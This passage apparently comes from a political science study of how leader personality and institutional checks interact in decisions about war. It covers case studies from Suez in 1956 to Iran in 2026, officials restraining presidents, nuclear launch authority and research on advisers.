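A leader's traits and the constraints on that leader are related even before the leader does anything, although most statistical tests of institutions treat them as separate facts about a country. Hermann and colleagues report a correlation (gamma) of 0.56 between regime type and sensitivity to the political setting among 110 heads of state in office between 1959 and 1987. This means that when two leaders differ in both respects, the leader of the more democratic country is the more sensitive one 78 percent of the time.

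Such a correlation leaves fewer challengers to study in democracies. It can also create a false interaction if the trait's effect is nonlinear. Suppose that in every country, boldness makes little difference among cautious leaders and a large difference among very bold ones. If the boldest leaders are mostly autocrats, a linear model will show a steeper slope in autocracies, and the difference will wrongly appear to be an effect of democratic institutions.

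The bias can be worse when leaders change the constraint themselves. As an invented example, suppose that institutions have no effect on gambling. Leaders gamble in 4 percent of calm years and 12 percent of dangerous ones, and being bold raises either rate by 2 percentage points. Half of all years are dangerous, half of all leaders are bold, and there are as many democracies as autocracies. Constraint is always weak in autocracies and strong in democracies, except when bold democratic leaders weaken it by taking emergency powers in dangerous years.

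| Leader | Weak constraint when deciding | Strong constraint when deciding | Autocracy by default | Democracy by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Bold | 11.3% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Gap | +3.3 points | −2 points | +2 points | +2 points |

Bold democratic leaders in dangerous years have moved into the weakly constrained group, leaving only their calm years in the strongly constrained group. A researcher who measures constraint at the time of the decision will therefore wrongly conclude that strong institutions reverse the effect of boldness. Sorting countries by their default institutions, as they stood before any of these leaders took office, gives the correct effect of 2 points in both groups.

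The default score has a drawback when institutions do restrain leaders. In the model from the first section, a leader one standard deviation bolder than average gambles in 13.2 percent of years if constraint stays at 0.8, and in 15.6 percent if the leader reduces it to 0.4. A study based on default scores would count the extra 2.4 points as part of the effect of choosing that leader in that country. That total is the right figure for a party choosing a candidate, but it understates how much the institutions could restrain the leader if constraint did not fall. To estimate the two separately, researchers would also have to treat constraint as an outcome and measure how far it falls under leaders whose earlier speech marked them as challengers.

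## Five military decisions and the democratic checks they met

Five decisions about using force, from Suez in 1956 to Iran in 2026, show constraints on leaders in more detail than a country's yearly score can. In each case, it matters what the leader wanted, who could have stopped the leader, and what those people knew in time to act.

### Who has to agree to a war

Some democracies require a leader to get consent before the fighting starts, and others require it only for the fighting to continue. The German government needs parliament's approval before it sends troops into combat abroad. Under Turkey's constitution, parliament decides whether to send troops abroad or let foreign troops in. A British prime minister needs no such consent, although governments since 2003 have usually held a vote first.

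The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. But the law professor Tom Ginsburg notes in *War and Constitutional Design* that presidents have routinely fought limited wars without authorisation since the Korean War. Congress tried to regain control with the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. The resolution requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more days if needed to withdraw the troops safely.

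The 1973 law also let the two chambers order a withdrawal by simple majority, without the president's signature. Most lawyers think a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such orders unenforceable. Congress can still pass an ordinary bill to end a war, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. Just Security calls this an inversion of the Constitution, under which a president needs a majority in Congress to start a war.

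Ginsburg argues that control after the fact is a poor substitute for approval in advance, because wars are hard to reverse. Legislators can cut off funding, but few want to do so while troops are in the field. Even some people who had opposed invading Iraq later supported sending more troops there.

### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wanted to take back the canal and remove Nasser from power. In late October, British, French and Israeli representatives met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, and agreed that Israel would invade Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene on the pretext of separating the two armies.

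The cabinet could have stopped Eden, but its members had accepted in July that Britain might use force as a last resort. On 23 October Eden told them that secret talks with Israel had taken place. Two days later he asked them how Britain should respond if Israel attacked, without revealing that Israel had signed an agreement to do so. Several ministers had doubts. Two junior ministers resigned once the fighting began, but nobody left the cabinet. Eden also avoided the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, who thought an attack would be illegal.

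Parliament learned of the plan on 30 October, when Eden announced an ultimatum to Egypt and Israel. British aircraft began bombing the next day. On 1 November the government defeated a censure motion by 324 votes to 255.

President Dwight Eisenhower had been warning Eden against force for months. Investors were selling pounds, and the American government refused to support an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund while Britain kept fighting. On 6 November the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, who had been one of the keenest supporters of the invasion, told the cabinet that Britain could not defend the pound without American help. The cabinet agreed to a ceasefire that day, with British troops only part of the way down the canal. The troops left in December, and Eden resigned in January, citing his health.

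The effective check on Britain at Suez was pressure from an ally, the United States. It worked because Britain needed American financial support, but it came a week after the bombing began. Eden was ill and taking stimulants, and some historians blame his judgement. But the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, took the same risk, and Macmillan, who replaced Eden, had urged Eden to use force. Eden's temperament may explain the deception better than it explains the decision to use force.

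### Iraq, 2003

George W. Bush wanted to remove Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq, and Congress could have refused to authorise the use of force. In October 2002, five months before the invasion, the House of Representatives authorised it by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. Members relied on the executive's intelligence, and a classified assessment of Iraq's weapons reached them little more than a week before the vote. In it, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but few members read the full document.

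Congress's advance vote gave Bush political cover and did not slow him down. Ginsburg attributes the delay before the invasion to Bush's decision to seek United Nations approval, not to resistance in Congress.

In Britain, Tony Blair wanted to fight alongside the United States. The political scientist Stephen Dyson reconstructs how Blair pursued this aim in *Personality and Foreign Policy* (2006). Minutes of a meeting in July 2002 show Blair's inner circle already working on the assumption that Britain would join any military action. In August he still resisted ministers' requests for a full cabinet discussion because, he said, decisions were a long way off. The cabinet committee that should have examined the details never met.

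Ministers also had incomplete legal advice. On 7 March 2003 the attorney general told Blair in a 13-page document that the legal case for war was reasonable, but warned that a court might disagree. Ten days later the cabinet received a one-page summary without the warnings. Clare Short, the development secretary, tried to question the attorney general at that meeting and wrote that her attempt failed.

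The House of Commons voted on the use of force on 18 March, two days before the invasion. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, had resigned from the cabinet the day before. An amendment declaring the case for war unproven won the support of 139 Labour MPs, a large revolt against their own government. Blair survived it because most Conservatives backed him, and the government's motion passed by 412 votes to 149. By then about 45,000 British personnel were in the Gulf region or on their way. A defeat would have forced Blair to withdraw them just before the invasion, which made it harder for doubtful MPs to vote no.

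Investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq, and 179 British service personnel died there. Labour won the 2005 election, but its majority fell from 167 seats to 66. Deighton (2005), in *Foreign Policy of British Prime Minister Tony Blair*, describes trust in Blair as an issue in that campaign. Voters therefore punished Blair for the war two years after it began, but left him in office.

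### Whether another prime minister would have stayed out

One senior minister believed that Britain would not have fought alongside Bush under any prime minister other than Blair. Dyson tested this claim with leadership trait analysis, the method of scoring speech described in the previous section. Dyson scored every answer Blair gave to foreign policy questions in the Commons from his first day in office to the eve of the Iraq war, more than 140,000 words. Dyson scored the other 11 prime ministers since 1945 in the same way, and Blair stood out from them on three of the seven traits.

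| Trait | Blair | Average of the 12 prime ministers | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's control over events | 0.45 | 0.33 | +2.4 |
| Need for power | 0.30 | 0.22 | +2.7 |
| Conceptual complexity | 0.50 | 0.55 | −1.3 |

Dyson counts a score as distinctive if it is more than one standard deviation from the average. By that standard, a typical leader would have about two distinctive scores out of seven by chance, so Blair's complexity score means little. His other two scores are much rarer, and in Margaret Hermann's scheme the combination identifies a leader who challenges constraints.

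The data are unusually good for research of this kind because prime ministers do not see most questions in advance, and Blair can be compared with other prime ministers, a more relevant group than leaders from around the world. His scores might still have reflected the build-up to war rather than his character, so Dyson scored his answers on Iraq separately. The scores for complexity and belief in control did not change, and need for power fell to 0.26, which is still high for a prime minister.

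Blair's conduct matched the scores. He was confident that he could win over Parliament, the public and the United Nations. In January 2003 he told a colleague that UN backing would come in any conceivable circumstances, but it never did. He worked through a small group of hand-picked advisers and spoke of Saddam in terms of good and evil. But Dyson knew what Blair had done before testing whether the scores predicted it, and several of the accounts of his conduct come from ministers who had resigned over the war.

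There is good evidence that Britain had a choice. Bush offered Blair a way out when opposition grew in Britain, and the American defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said publicly that the invasion could proceed without British troops. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, suggested giving political support without sending troops. In the 1960s Harold Wilson had refused to send troops to Vietnam despite repeated American requests. Blair had also argued for confronting Saddam since 1997, before Bush took office, so he was not simply following Washington.

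The case against Dyson's conclusion depends on who else might have been prime minister. Gordon Brown, Blair's most likely replacement, supported the war in cabinet and told a public inquiry in 2010 that it had been the right decision. The Conservative leader, Iain Duncan Smith, was at least as keen on it as Blair. Dyson points out that France and Germany, also American allies, opposed the war. But Australia and Poland sent combat troops under leaders quite unlike Blair.

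Dyson accepts that the records are incomplete and that one episode cannot support a general rule. *The Blair Identity* (2009) pairs Blair with Eden as prime ministers who strongly believed they could control events, but this second case was chosen for its known outcome, so it can illustrate the argument but cannot test it.

Blair's character clearly shaped how Britain made the decision, and probably the scale of its contribution. It is much less certain that another prime minister would have stayed out altogether. Under a different leader, Britain might have done what Straw proposed and provided bases and diplomatic support but no invasion force. The war did not depend on Blair, since the United States was ready to fight without him.

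### The Turkish parliament, 1 March 2003

The United States also planned to invade Iraq from the north, through Turkey. The Turkish government asked parliament to admit up to 62,000 American troops and to allow Turkish forces to enter Iraq. In return, the United States had offered about $6 billion in grants, which Turkey could use to get much larger loans. American ships loaded with tanks were already waiting off the coast.

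The constitution required parliament's consent before the government could admit the troops. The governing party, the AKP, held about two-thirds of the seats, and its leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted the motion to pass. But polls found overwhelming opposition to the war. Party leaders did not force their members to vote for the motion, and the generals, who had great influence at the time, gave no clear recommendation.

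The vote was 264 in favour and 250 against, with 19 abstentions. The constitution requires a majority of the members present, which was 267, so the motion failed by three votes. About a hundred AKP members had voted against it, abstained or stayed away. The motion to let the troops in would have passed with the same votes in the British House of Commons, where abstentions do not count.

The vote kept American ground forces from invading through Turkey, but it did not prevent the war. The United States sent the division to Kuwait and attacked from the south. On 20 March the Turkish parliament agreed to open the country's airspace to American aircraft.

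The vote probably did not restrain a bold leader, because the prime minister, Abdullah Gül, was a reluctant sponsor of the motion and had spent weeks trying to organise a diplomatic alternative to war. Approving the motion was risky, but so was rejecting it, because Turkey's economy was weak and its government could not know how Washington would react.

### Syria, August 2013

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Barack Obama and the British prime minister, David Cameron, blamed the Syrian government and prepared limited air strikes.

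Cameron recalled Parliament from its summer break, although the law did not require him to. His motion supported military action only in principle and promised a second vote before British forces took part. UN inspectors had not yet reported. The government published a short summary of its intelligence, but many MPs remembered Iraq and would not take its word. The Commons defeated the motion on 29 August by 285 votes to 272. Thirty Conservatives and nine of their Liberal Democrat coalition partners voted against it. Seven MPs could have reversed the result by switching sides. Cameron immediately promised to respect the vote.

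Obama insisted that he could order strikes on Syria without Congress, and the navy had ships in position. Two days after the British vote, he surprised his advisers by asking Congress for authorisation. Ginsburg notes that he was careful not to promise to abide by its decision. He soon looked likely to lose in the House. Then Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, Obama accepted, and Congress never voted.

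Nobody can know whether Obama would have attacked if Congress had voted against it. Ginsburg concludes only that Obama and Cameron made military action politically harder by going to reluctant legislatures, and that this contributed to their retreat. In Britain the link is direct, because Cameron dropped the plan within minutes of the vote. In the United States, the Russian offer and Obama's own doubts are also plausible causes.

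In 2013, both leaders submitted to a check they could legally have avoided, as constraint respecters would. After another chemical attack in April 2017, Donald Trump bombed a Syrian air base without asking Congress. A year later, he and the British prime minister, Theresa May, ordered further strikes without a vote in either country, though the legal rules had not changed. The later strikes were brief, so they may have seemed less risky, but a check that leaders can choose to skip is a weak protection against those who don't want to be constrained.

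It is also debatable whether the legislatures prevented a bad gamble. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals without the use of force, but it had evidently kept or rebuilt some chemical weapons capacity, since UN investigators found that its air force used sarin in 2017.

### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump said the aim was to remove imminent threats and called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026).

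Trump had heard strong warnings at a meeting a few days before the attack, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told him that killing Khamenei could bring harder-line rulers to power, and that Iran would probably close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American forces. Military leaders warned of casualties and depleted weapons stocks. Other senior aides and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran was at its weakest in decades. The account comes from unnamed people who spoke after the war had gone badly, so they had reason to emphasise the warnings, but much of what Gabbard reportedly predicted did happen.

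Congress had time to act before the war. The military build-up near Iran had begun in late December. According to JNS, the Republican Thomas Massie and the Democrat Ro Khanna had introduced a resolution in June 2025 to limit military action. The House did not vote on it until 5 March 2026, the sixth day of the war, and rejected it 219 to 212. Only two Republicans supported it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate had blocked a similar measure the day before, with a single Republican in favour.

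The attack changed some votes. Jewish Insider (2026) names two Democrats who said before the war that they would oppose the resolution but then supported it. Republican leaders argued that Trump had not needed permission. A briefing from the Senate Republican Leader (2026) quoted a Democratic senator who said in 2011 that presidents of both parties had acted without express authorisation.

Under the War Powers Resolution, Trump had until 1 May to end the operation or obtain approval. On that day he told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on 7 April. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, finds this hard to accept, because the navy was blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April. Earlier presidents also used strained readings of the law to avoid the deadline. Anderson adds that the law retained some influence,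 because Trump still tried to appear to comply, partly by adjusting the pace of operations.

Opposition in Congress grew slowly. A war powers resolution failed in the House by a single vote in April, as States Newsroom's *US House narrowly defeats resolution limiting Trump war powers* (2026) reported, and another failed on a tie in May. The House passed one on 3 June by 215 votes to 208, and the Senate followed on 23 June by 50 to 48. Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026) notes that four Republicans voted for it and that the absence of two others affected the outcome.

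Congress's votes to halt the Iran war were the first time since 1973 that both chambers had told a president to withdraw forces from hostilities, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force. An ordinary bill would have faced a veto, and with the same attendance, opponents of the war would have needed 16 more senators and 67 more representatives to override it.

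Trump declared the ceasefire over in July and resumed the bombing. On 23 July the House passed a second resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar one by 49 votes to 47 (Associated Press, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). Another attempt failed in the Senate by one vote on 24 September (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, 2026).

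The courts offered no quick remedy. Federal judges have avoided disputes over war powers for half a century and usually hold that individual legislators have no right to sue. Anderson thinks a case is more likely to succeed than it once was, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that judges should decide whether a president has broken a statute, even in foreign affairs. The legal experts in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) agreed that service members sent to fight would have the strongest claim, but the war would continue while judges considered it.

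Congress's most powerful tool is its control of funding. The Congressional Research Service cites a briefing in which Pentagon officials said the first six days cost more than $11.3 billion. It also cites press reports that the Pentagon wanted another $200 billion. A president can start a war with the forces and weapons already available, but a long war eventually requires new funds. In 1973 Congress cut off funding to end the bombing of Cambodia, years after it had begun.

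America's closest partner in the war had pressed for it. Other governments had some influence over how America fought it. In early May, Trump suspended a naval operation in the Strait of Hormuz after two days, reportedly because foreign diplomats feared it would wreck peace talks. But no ally had the financial leverage over Washington that Eisenhower had over London in 1956.

Advisers may have had more effect in July than in February. Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, raised concerns at a White House meeting on 24 July, as the bombing appeared to pause. ABC News' *Why Trump held off on latest Iran escalation threat* (2026) also describes a meeting on options and concerns before Trump held back. The timing suggests that the advisers influenced him, although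 rising fuel prices and the approaching elections gave him other reasons for caution.

Ynet reported that by late August the war had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members, that Iran's Revolutionary Guards still controlled the country, and that Trump's approval ratings had fallen to the lowest of his presidency. He had turned to sanctions and the blockade. Congress and public opinion had made the war more politically damaging for him, but they had not prevented or ended it.

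It is harder to tell how much depended on Trump's own character. Vance, who would have replaced him, opposed escalation in July, but that is weak evidence of what he would have done in February, before anyone knew how the war would go. Netanyahu's argument that Iran was unusually weak might have tempted another president too.

### Why some checks came in time

The five cases contain seven national decisions, because Britain and the United States each made one on Iraq and one on Syria.

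| Decision | Vote before action | Information from outside the leader's circle | Dissent in the leader's party | Could force legally come first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Suez | None | Very little | Slight | Yes | Attack, then retreat under American pressure |
| US, Iraq | Won | Little | Slight | Disputed | War |
| Britain, Iraq | Won | Little | 139 MPs | Yes | War |
| Turkey, US troops | Lost | Open public debate | About 100 members | No | No invasion through Turkey |
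| Britain, Syria | Lost | Some | 30 MPs | Yes | No strike |
| US, Syria | Requested, not held | Some | Substantial | Disputed | No strike |
| US, Iran | None | Warnings kept inside government | 3 members at first | Disputed | War |

In both cases where the leader used force without a prior vote, the legislature failed to stop the war in its first weeks. An advance vote gave legislators a real chance to refuse, though Bush and Blair both won theirs. The timing of an advance vote also matters. Congress voted on Iraq five months before the invasion, before the inspectors had returned, while the Commons voted so late that the army was already in place.

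Dissent in the leader's party was not enough to defeat a motion if the opposition supplied the missing votes. Blair won in 2003 despite a revolt more than four times as large as the one among Cameron's Conservatives in 2013, because the Conservatives supported the war, whereas Labour opposed Cameron's motion. Blair would have lost if the Conservatives had voted against him as Labour did against Cameron. Counting only rebels would therefore give a misleading measure of how close each leader came to defeat.

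Information matters most when the argument for war rests on secrets. Members of Congress and MPs could not check the claims about Iraqi weapons themselves, whereas Turkish legislators needed no secret intelligence to decide whether they wanted a foreign army to cross their country. In the Iran case, the president received an accurate warning, but the people whose votes it might have changed did not. Washington insiders often favour force, but in this case the officials who urged caution had no way to make their advice binding.

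Once fighting starts, legislators have to decide whether to abandon a war, as members of Congress had to in 2026, rather than whether to begin one, as they had to in October 2002. During the July 2026 debate, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee read out the names of the 18 dead and argued that belittling the mission demeaned their service. The deaths gave opponents a reason to end the war, but made it harder for the president's party to admit that it had been a mistake.

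Seven decisions are too few to separate these influences. Both decisions that ended in a lost vote involved a prior vote, open doubts about the case for action and a divided governing party, so no one can tell which of the three was essential.

### Gambles that nobody proposed

Historians remember Suez and Iraq because they went badly, and a list of such cases exaggerates how often checks fail. Suppose leaders consider 100 risky operations. They drop 60 without telling anyone, because they expect ministers or legislators to refuse. Cabinets quietly reject another 25, and legislatures vote down 5 of the 15 that become public. A historian who studied only those 15 would find that checks failed two-thirds of the time, even though they stopped 90 of the 100 operations.

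However, a leader's choice not to go to war does not prove that a check worked. Wilson kept British troops out of Vietnam while leading a party that was hostile to the war, and for part of that time his majority was only a few seats. Fear of his own MPs may have restrained him, or he may never have wanted to fight. The evidence is clearer for Cameron. After his defeat over Syria, he waited more than two years before asking the Commons to approve bombing there, this time against Islamic State, and he asked only when he was confident of winning.

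Statistics on many countries depend less on a few famous failures. Ginsburg combined data on national constitutions with records of militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, and found that states used force abroad less readily when their legislatures had a role in decisions about war. But these states were no more likely to win the wars they fought. If their legislatures were good at rejecting the worst gambles, they should have won more often. Constitutions that give legislatures a say over war also tend to give them more power in general, so the war-powers rule itself may not explain why these states used force less readily.

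## Officials who restrain the head of government from inside

Officials warned Trump about attacking Iran, but he was free to ignore them. Some officials go further and restrain the head of government they work for by changing, slowing or stopping a decision the leader has made or is about to make.

| Form of restraint | What the official does | How the leader can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Argued advice | Tries to change the leader's mind | Ignore it |
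| Delay | Asks for more studies, cites practical problems or simply waits | Repeat the order and check on it |
| Demand for a written order | Makes the leader take responsibility on paper | Sign |
| Refusal | Declines to carry out the order | Find someone who will |
| Resignation | Leaves, perhaps in public | Appoint a successor |
| Formal removal | Starts a legal procedure to take away the leader's powers | Contest it, or dismiss the officials first |

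In March 2003 Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of Britain's armed forces, demanded a clear assurance that invading Iraq would be lawful. He got it, and the war went ahead. A demand like this stops only a leader who is unwilling to take responsibility for the order.

Formal removal is the most drastic and rarest form of restraint. Under the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve. If the president disagrees, two-thirds of both chambers of Congress must back the declaration. The procedure is meant for incapacity, not bad judgment, and no vice president has ever tried it.

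Delay and refusal work because leaders need people to carry out their orders. AI systems could reduce that dependence. Both tactics are hard to study because officials who stall usually hide it at the time, and those who talk about it later may exaggerate their role.

### Laird and Nixon's orders

In April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance plane over international waters, killing all 31 people on board. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to retaliate. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird warned that this could start a second war in Asia, for which the United States lacked troops and ammunition. *Melvin Laird and Nixon's Quest for a Post-Vietnam Foreign Policy* (Hunt 2014), an official Pentagon history, reports that Laird and Secretary of State William Rogers threatened to resign if Nixon bombed North Korean air bases,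 and that this forced him to back down.

Nixon had other reasons to hold back. *North Korea Forced Richard Nixon's First Foreign Crisis*, published in The National Interest, reports that the top US military officer told him most of the options had drawbacks, and that the aircraft carriers he ordered to the area needed several days to arrive. Wampler (2010), in *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea*, a collection of declassified documents, describes Nixon's search for military options as frustrating. The threat to resign may have settled a decision that was already going against a strike.

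Laird's use of delay is clearer. During the crisis he halted reconnaissance flights without telling Nixon, who then announced at a press conference that the flights would have armed escorts. The National Interest reports that Nixon and Kissinger learned of the halt only after the crisis ended. Hunt adds that Laird deflected Nixon's repeated orders to resume the flights.

In a better-known story, which comes largely from Laird himself, Nixon ordered air strikes on Palestinian guerrillas in September 1970, and Laird put them off, blaming bad weather, until the president lost interest. The story fits Laird's conduct in 1969, but it is weaker evidence than an official history.

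Laird did not oppose every risk. He supported the bombing of enemy bases in neutral Cambodia and objected only to its secrecy. In October 1969 Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into helping end the Vietnam War. The records published by the National Security Archive cover the Pentagon's efforts to carry out that order.

Laird had unusual protection because he had powerful friends in Congress and Nixon had agreed, before appointing him, to let him choose his own military and civilian staff. Nixon and Kissinger responded by dealing privately with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When Laird left in 1973, Nixon resisted giving his successor, Elliot Richardson, the same control over appointments, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, another official history.

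### Schlesinger's instruction in 1974

James Schlesinger was defense secretary when the Watergate scandal forced Nixon to resign on 9 August 1974. Two weeks later, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him of any order from the White House and not to act without his approval. The OSD Historical Office says the reports came from Schlesinger himself, who had described the instruction at a lunch with journalists. Years later he repeated that any White House order that had not come through him "was to be sent to me directly and not to be acted upon."

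No document from the time confirms this, and History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that it never happened. On 8 August, General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent commanders a message urging vigilance. Two more messages went out the next day under Schlesinger's name. One passed on the thanks of the new president, Gerald Ford, to the armed forces, and the other promised him their loyalty. Neither mentioned a special check on orders.

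The story could be true despite the lack of documents. Troy (2017), in *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History*, reports that most historians believe it and suggests that nobody would have put such an instruction in writing. The popular historian Blaine Taylor dates the instruction to a July meeting between Schlesinger and Brown, and presents a later remark by Brown as confirmation. But Brown, as quoted, said only that the normal process would stop a president from getting an order to the troops without the Pentagon's knowledge, which is an ordinary safeguard rather than a new one.

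Schlesinger probably said something of the kind to Brown in private. There is no good evidence that it restrained Nixon, because nobody has shown that Nixon tried to use troops to stay in power. We therefore cannot tell from the episode whether officers would have obeyed the defense secretary over the president. The instruction Schlesinger described covered orders in general, although in many retellings he blocked a nuclear launch.

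### Milley's calls and meeting

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs under Trump, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. In their book *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa describe Milley as alarmed and acting on his own. In a passage quoted by the magazine *Coffee or Die*, they write that he felt he needed to be "pulling a Schlesinger" to contain Trump.

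Milley's sworn testimony to Congress in September 2021 made the calls sound more routine. Intelligence had suggested that China feared an American attack, and he said that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed him to make the October call. Eight people listened to that call and eleven to the January call, which he told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about soon afterwards. Christopher Miller, who had replaced Esper by January, said he had not authorised the January call. Milley testified that he had coordinated it with Miller's staff, so both accounts could be true.

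*Peril* also reports that Milley promised to warn Li before any attack. Milley told a House committee that he had said he would probably call, but only while assuring Li that there would be no attack. He was certain that Trump did not intend one. If Milley was right, the calls lowered the risk that China would misread American intentions but did not restrain Trump.

Later on 8 January the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, asked Milley what would stop Trump from launching nuclear weapons. He then gathered senior officers to go over the launch procedure. The book says he reminded them that he had to be involved and asked each to confirm it. Milley confirmed the meeting but called it a refresher, and said he had not tried to put himself in the chain of command. As in 1974, no launch order came, so there is no evidence of whether the officers would have involved him.

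### What officials can stop in a nuclear launch

An American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. No law requires the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs or Congress to agree. If there is time, the president first discusses the options with advisers, who can argue against a launch. The president then reads a code from a card, and officers check it and send an encrypted order to the crews. Land-based missiles could launch about five minutes later.

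The checks in this procedure establish that the order is genuine but don't assess whether it is wise. Rules that require two people to act together prevent a rogue officer from launching a missile, but they give neither person a say in the president's decision. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training for a missile crew, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

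Officers must refuse an illegal order, and this is the only proper way they could stop a president. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military could refuse an illegal nuclear order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly. Military lawyers review the standard war plans in advance, so an officer would have to argue that using an approved plan was illegal in the circumstances.

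Officers could more plausibly refuse a president's order for a nuclear strike if it came without warning in peacetime, when they would have time and reason to object. Refusal is least plausible when radar shows incoming missiles. At the end of his first week in office, Nixon attended a Pentagon briefing on the choice a president would face in that situation. Hoffman, in *What Nixon Could Teach Obama About Nukes*, quotes Kissinger as saying of Nixon that it "didn't fill him with enthusiasm".

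Officials may also have powers that add to the danger. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on the day Ford took office, he sent Schlesinger instructions on using nuclear weapons in a national emergency, under procedures dating from the Eisenhower administration. Eisenhower's original instructions let some commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. Such delegation makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but it also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

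### Whether advisers moderate a leader

These episodes involve unusual presidents and officials, but most restraint, if it exists, should come from ordinary meetings in which advisers talk a leader out of a bad idea. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on whether groups curb biases that make people more willing to risk conflict. These are the tendencies to reject an offer because an enemy made it, to assume that an enemy's harmful act was deliberate, and to gamble to avoid a certain loss, as a leader might by escalating a failing war.

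Groups in the study were about as biased as individuals. Having a leader who took the final decision made no significant difference, and diverse groups did no better than like-minded ones. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making". Her colleague Joshua Kertzer doubted that more discussion would have made Vladimir Putin less willing to take risks once the invasion of Ukraine was going badly.

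That last step goes beyond the experiments, which concern biases that most people share, whereas Putin's critics worry about what sets him apart. Suppose that people overestimate the chance of winning a war by 10 percentage points on average, and that individual estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. If five people average their independent estimates, the standard deviation falls to about 9 points, but the group is still 10 points too optimistic on average. Discussion could therefore dilute one leader's unusual views without reducing a shared bias. The participants were also not experienced officials discussing a real war.

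Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, involving 1,134 people in all. They estimated how hawkish each person was from that person's background, using a survey of the American foreign policy elite to learn which backgrounds went with hawkish views. They gave more weight to advisers who spoke more often.

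The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, a category that runs from verbal threats to the use of force. The model predicts 0.14 conflictual decisions per meeting when the advisers were at their most dovish and 0.42 when they were at their most hawkish, though few real changes of staff are that large. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 in the advisers' average hawkishness implies about 35 percent more conflictual decisions, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 12 to 62 percent.

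The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect. The predicted number of conflictual decisions was 0.26 under the most dovish president and 0.28 under the most hawkish. This agrees with Williams's finding that a leader's hawkishness mattered little in democracies. However, the data cover only eight presidents, so one unusual president could hide a real effect.

Presidents seemed to listen to their advisers. In a sample of the meetings, about a third of the presidents' contributions asked for information or opinions, and 64 percent of meetings included some disagreement. Hawkish advisers made conflict more likely under both hawkish and dovish presidents, so whether a president's team restrains or encourages risk depends on who is in it. Advisers can change what a president believes without offering or threatening anything, which makes their influence different from the bargaining that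 Saunders describes.

### Leaders choose their officials

The main weakness of restraint from inside is that leaders can choose advisers who agree with them and dismiss those who don't. Suppose, for example, that a decision depends 30 percent on the leader's appetite for risk and 70 percent on the advisers' average. If the advisers' views are unrelated to the leader's, a leader who is one unit bolder makes policy 0.3 units bolder. If the leader picks advisers who are half a unit bolder for each unit of the leader's boldness, the effect rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. If the advisers match the leader perfectly, the effect is 1, the same as if the leader had decided alone.

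Jost and colleagues found little sign of such matching during the Cold War. Only 4 to 18 percent of the variation in advisers' hawkishness was between administrations, partly because every president has to meet both generals and diplomats. More persuasively, advisers' hawkishness still predicted conflict across meetings under the same president. The result also held in monthly data on militarized disputes that ignored who attended meetings, so it doesn't depend on presidents who already wanted a fight inviting hawks. Presidents could still have appointed hawks because they expected trouble.

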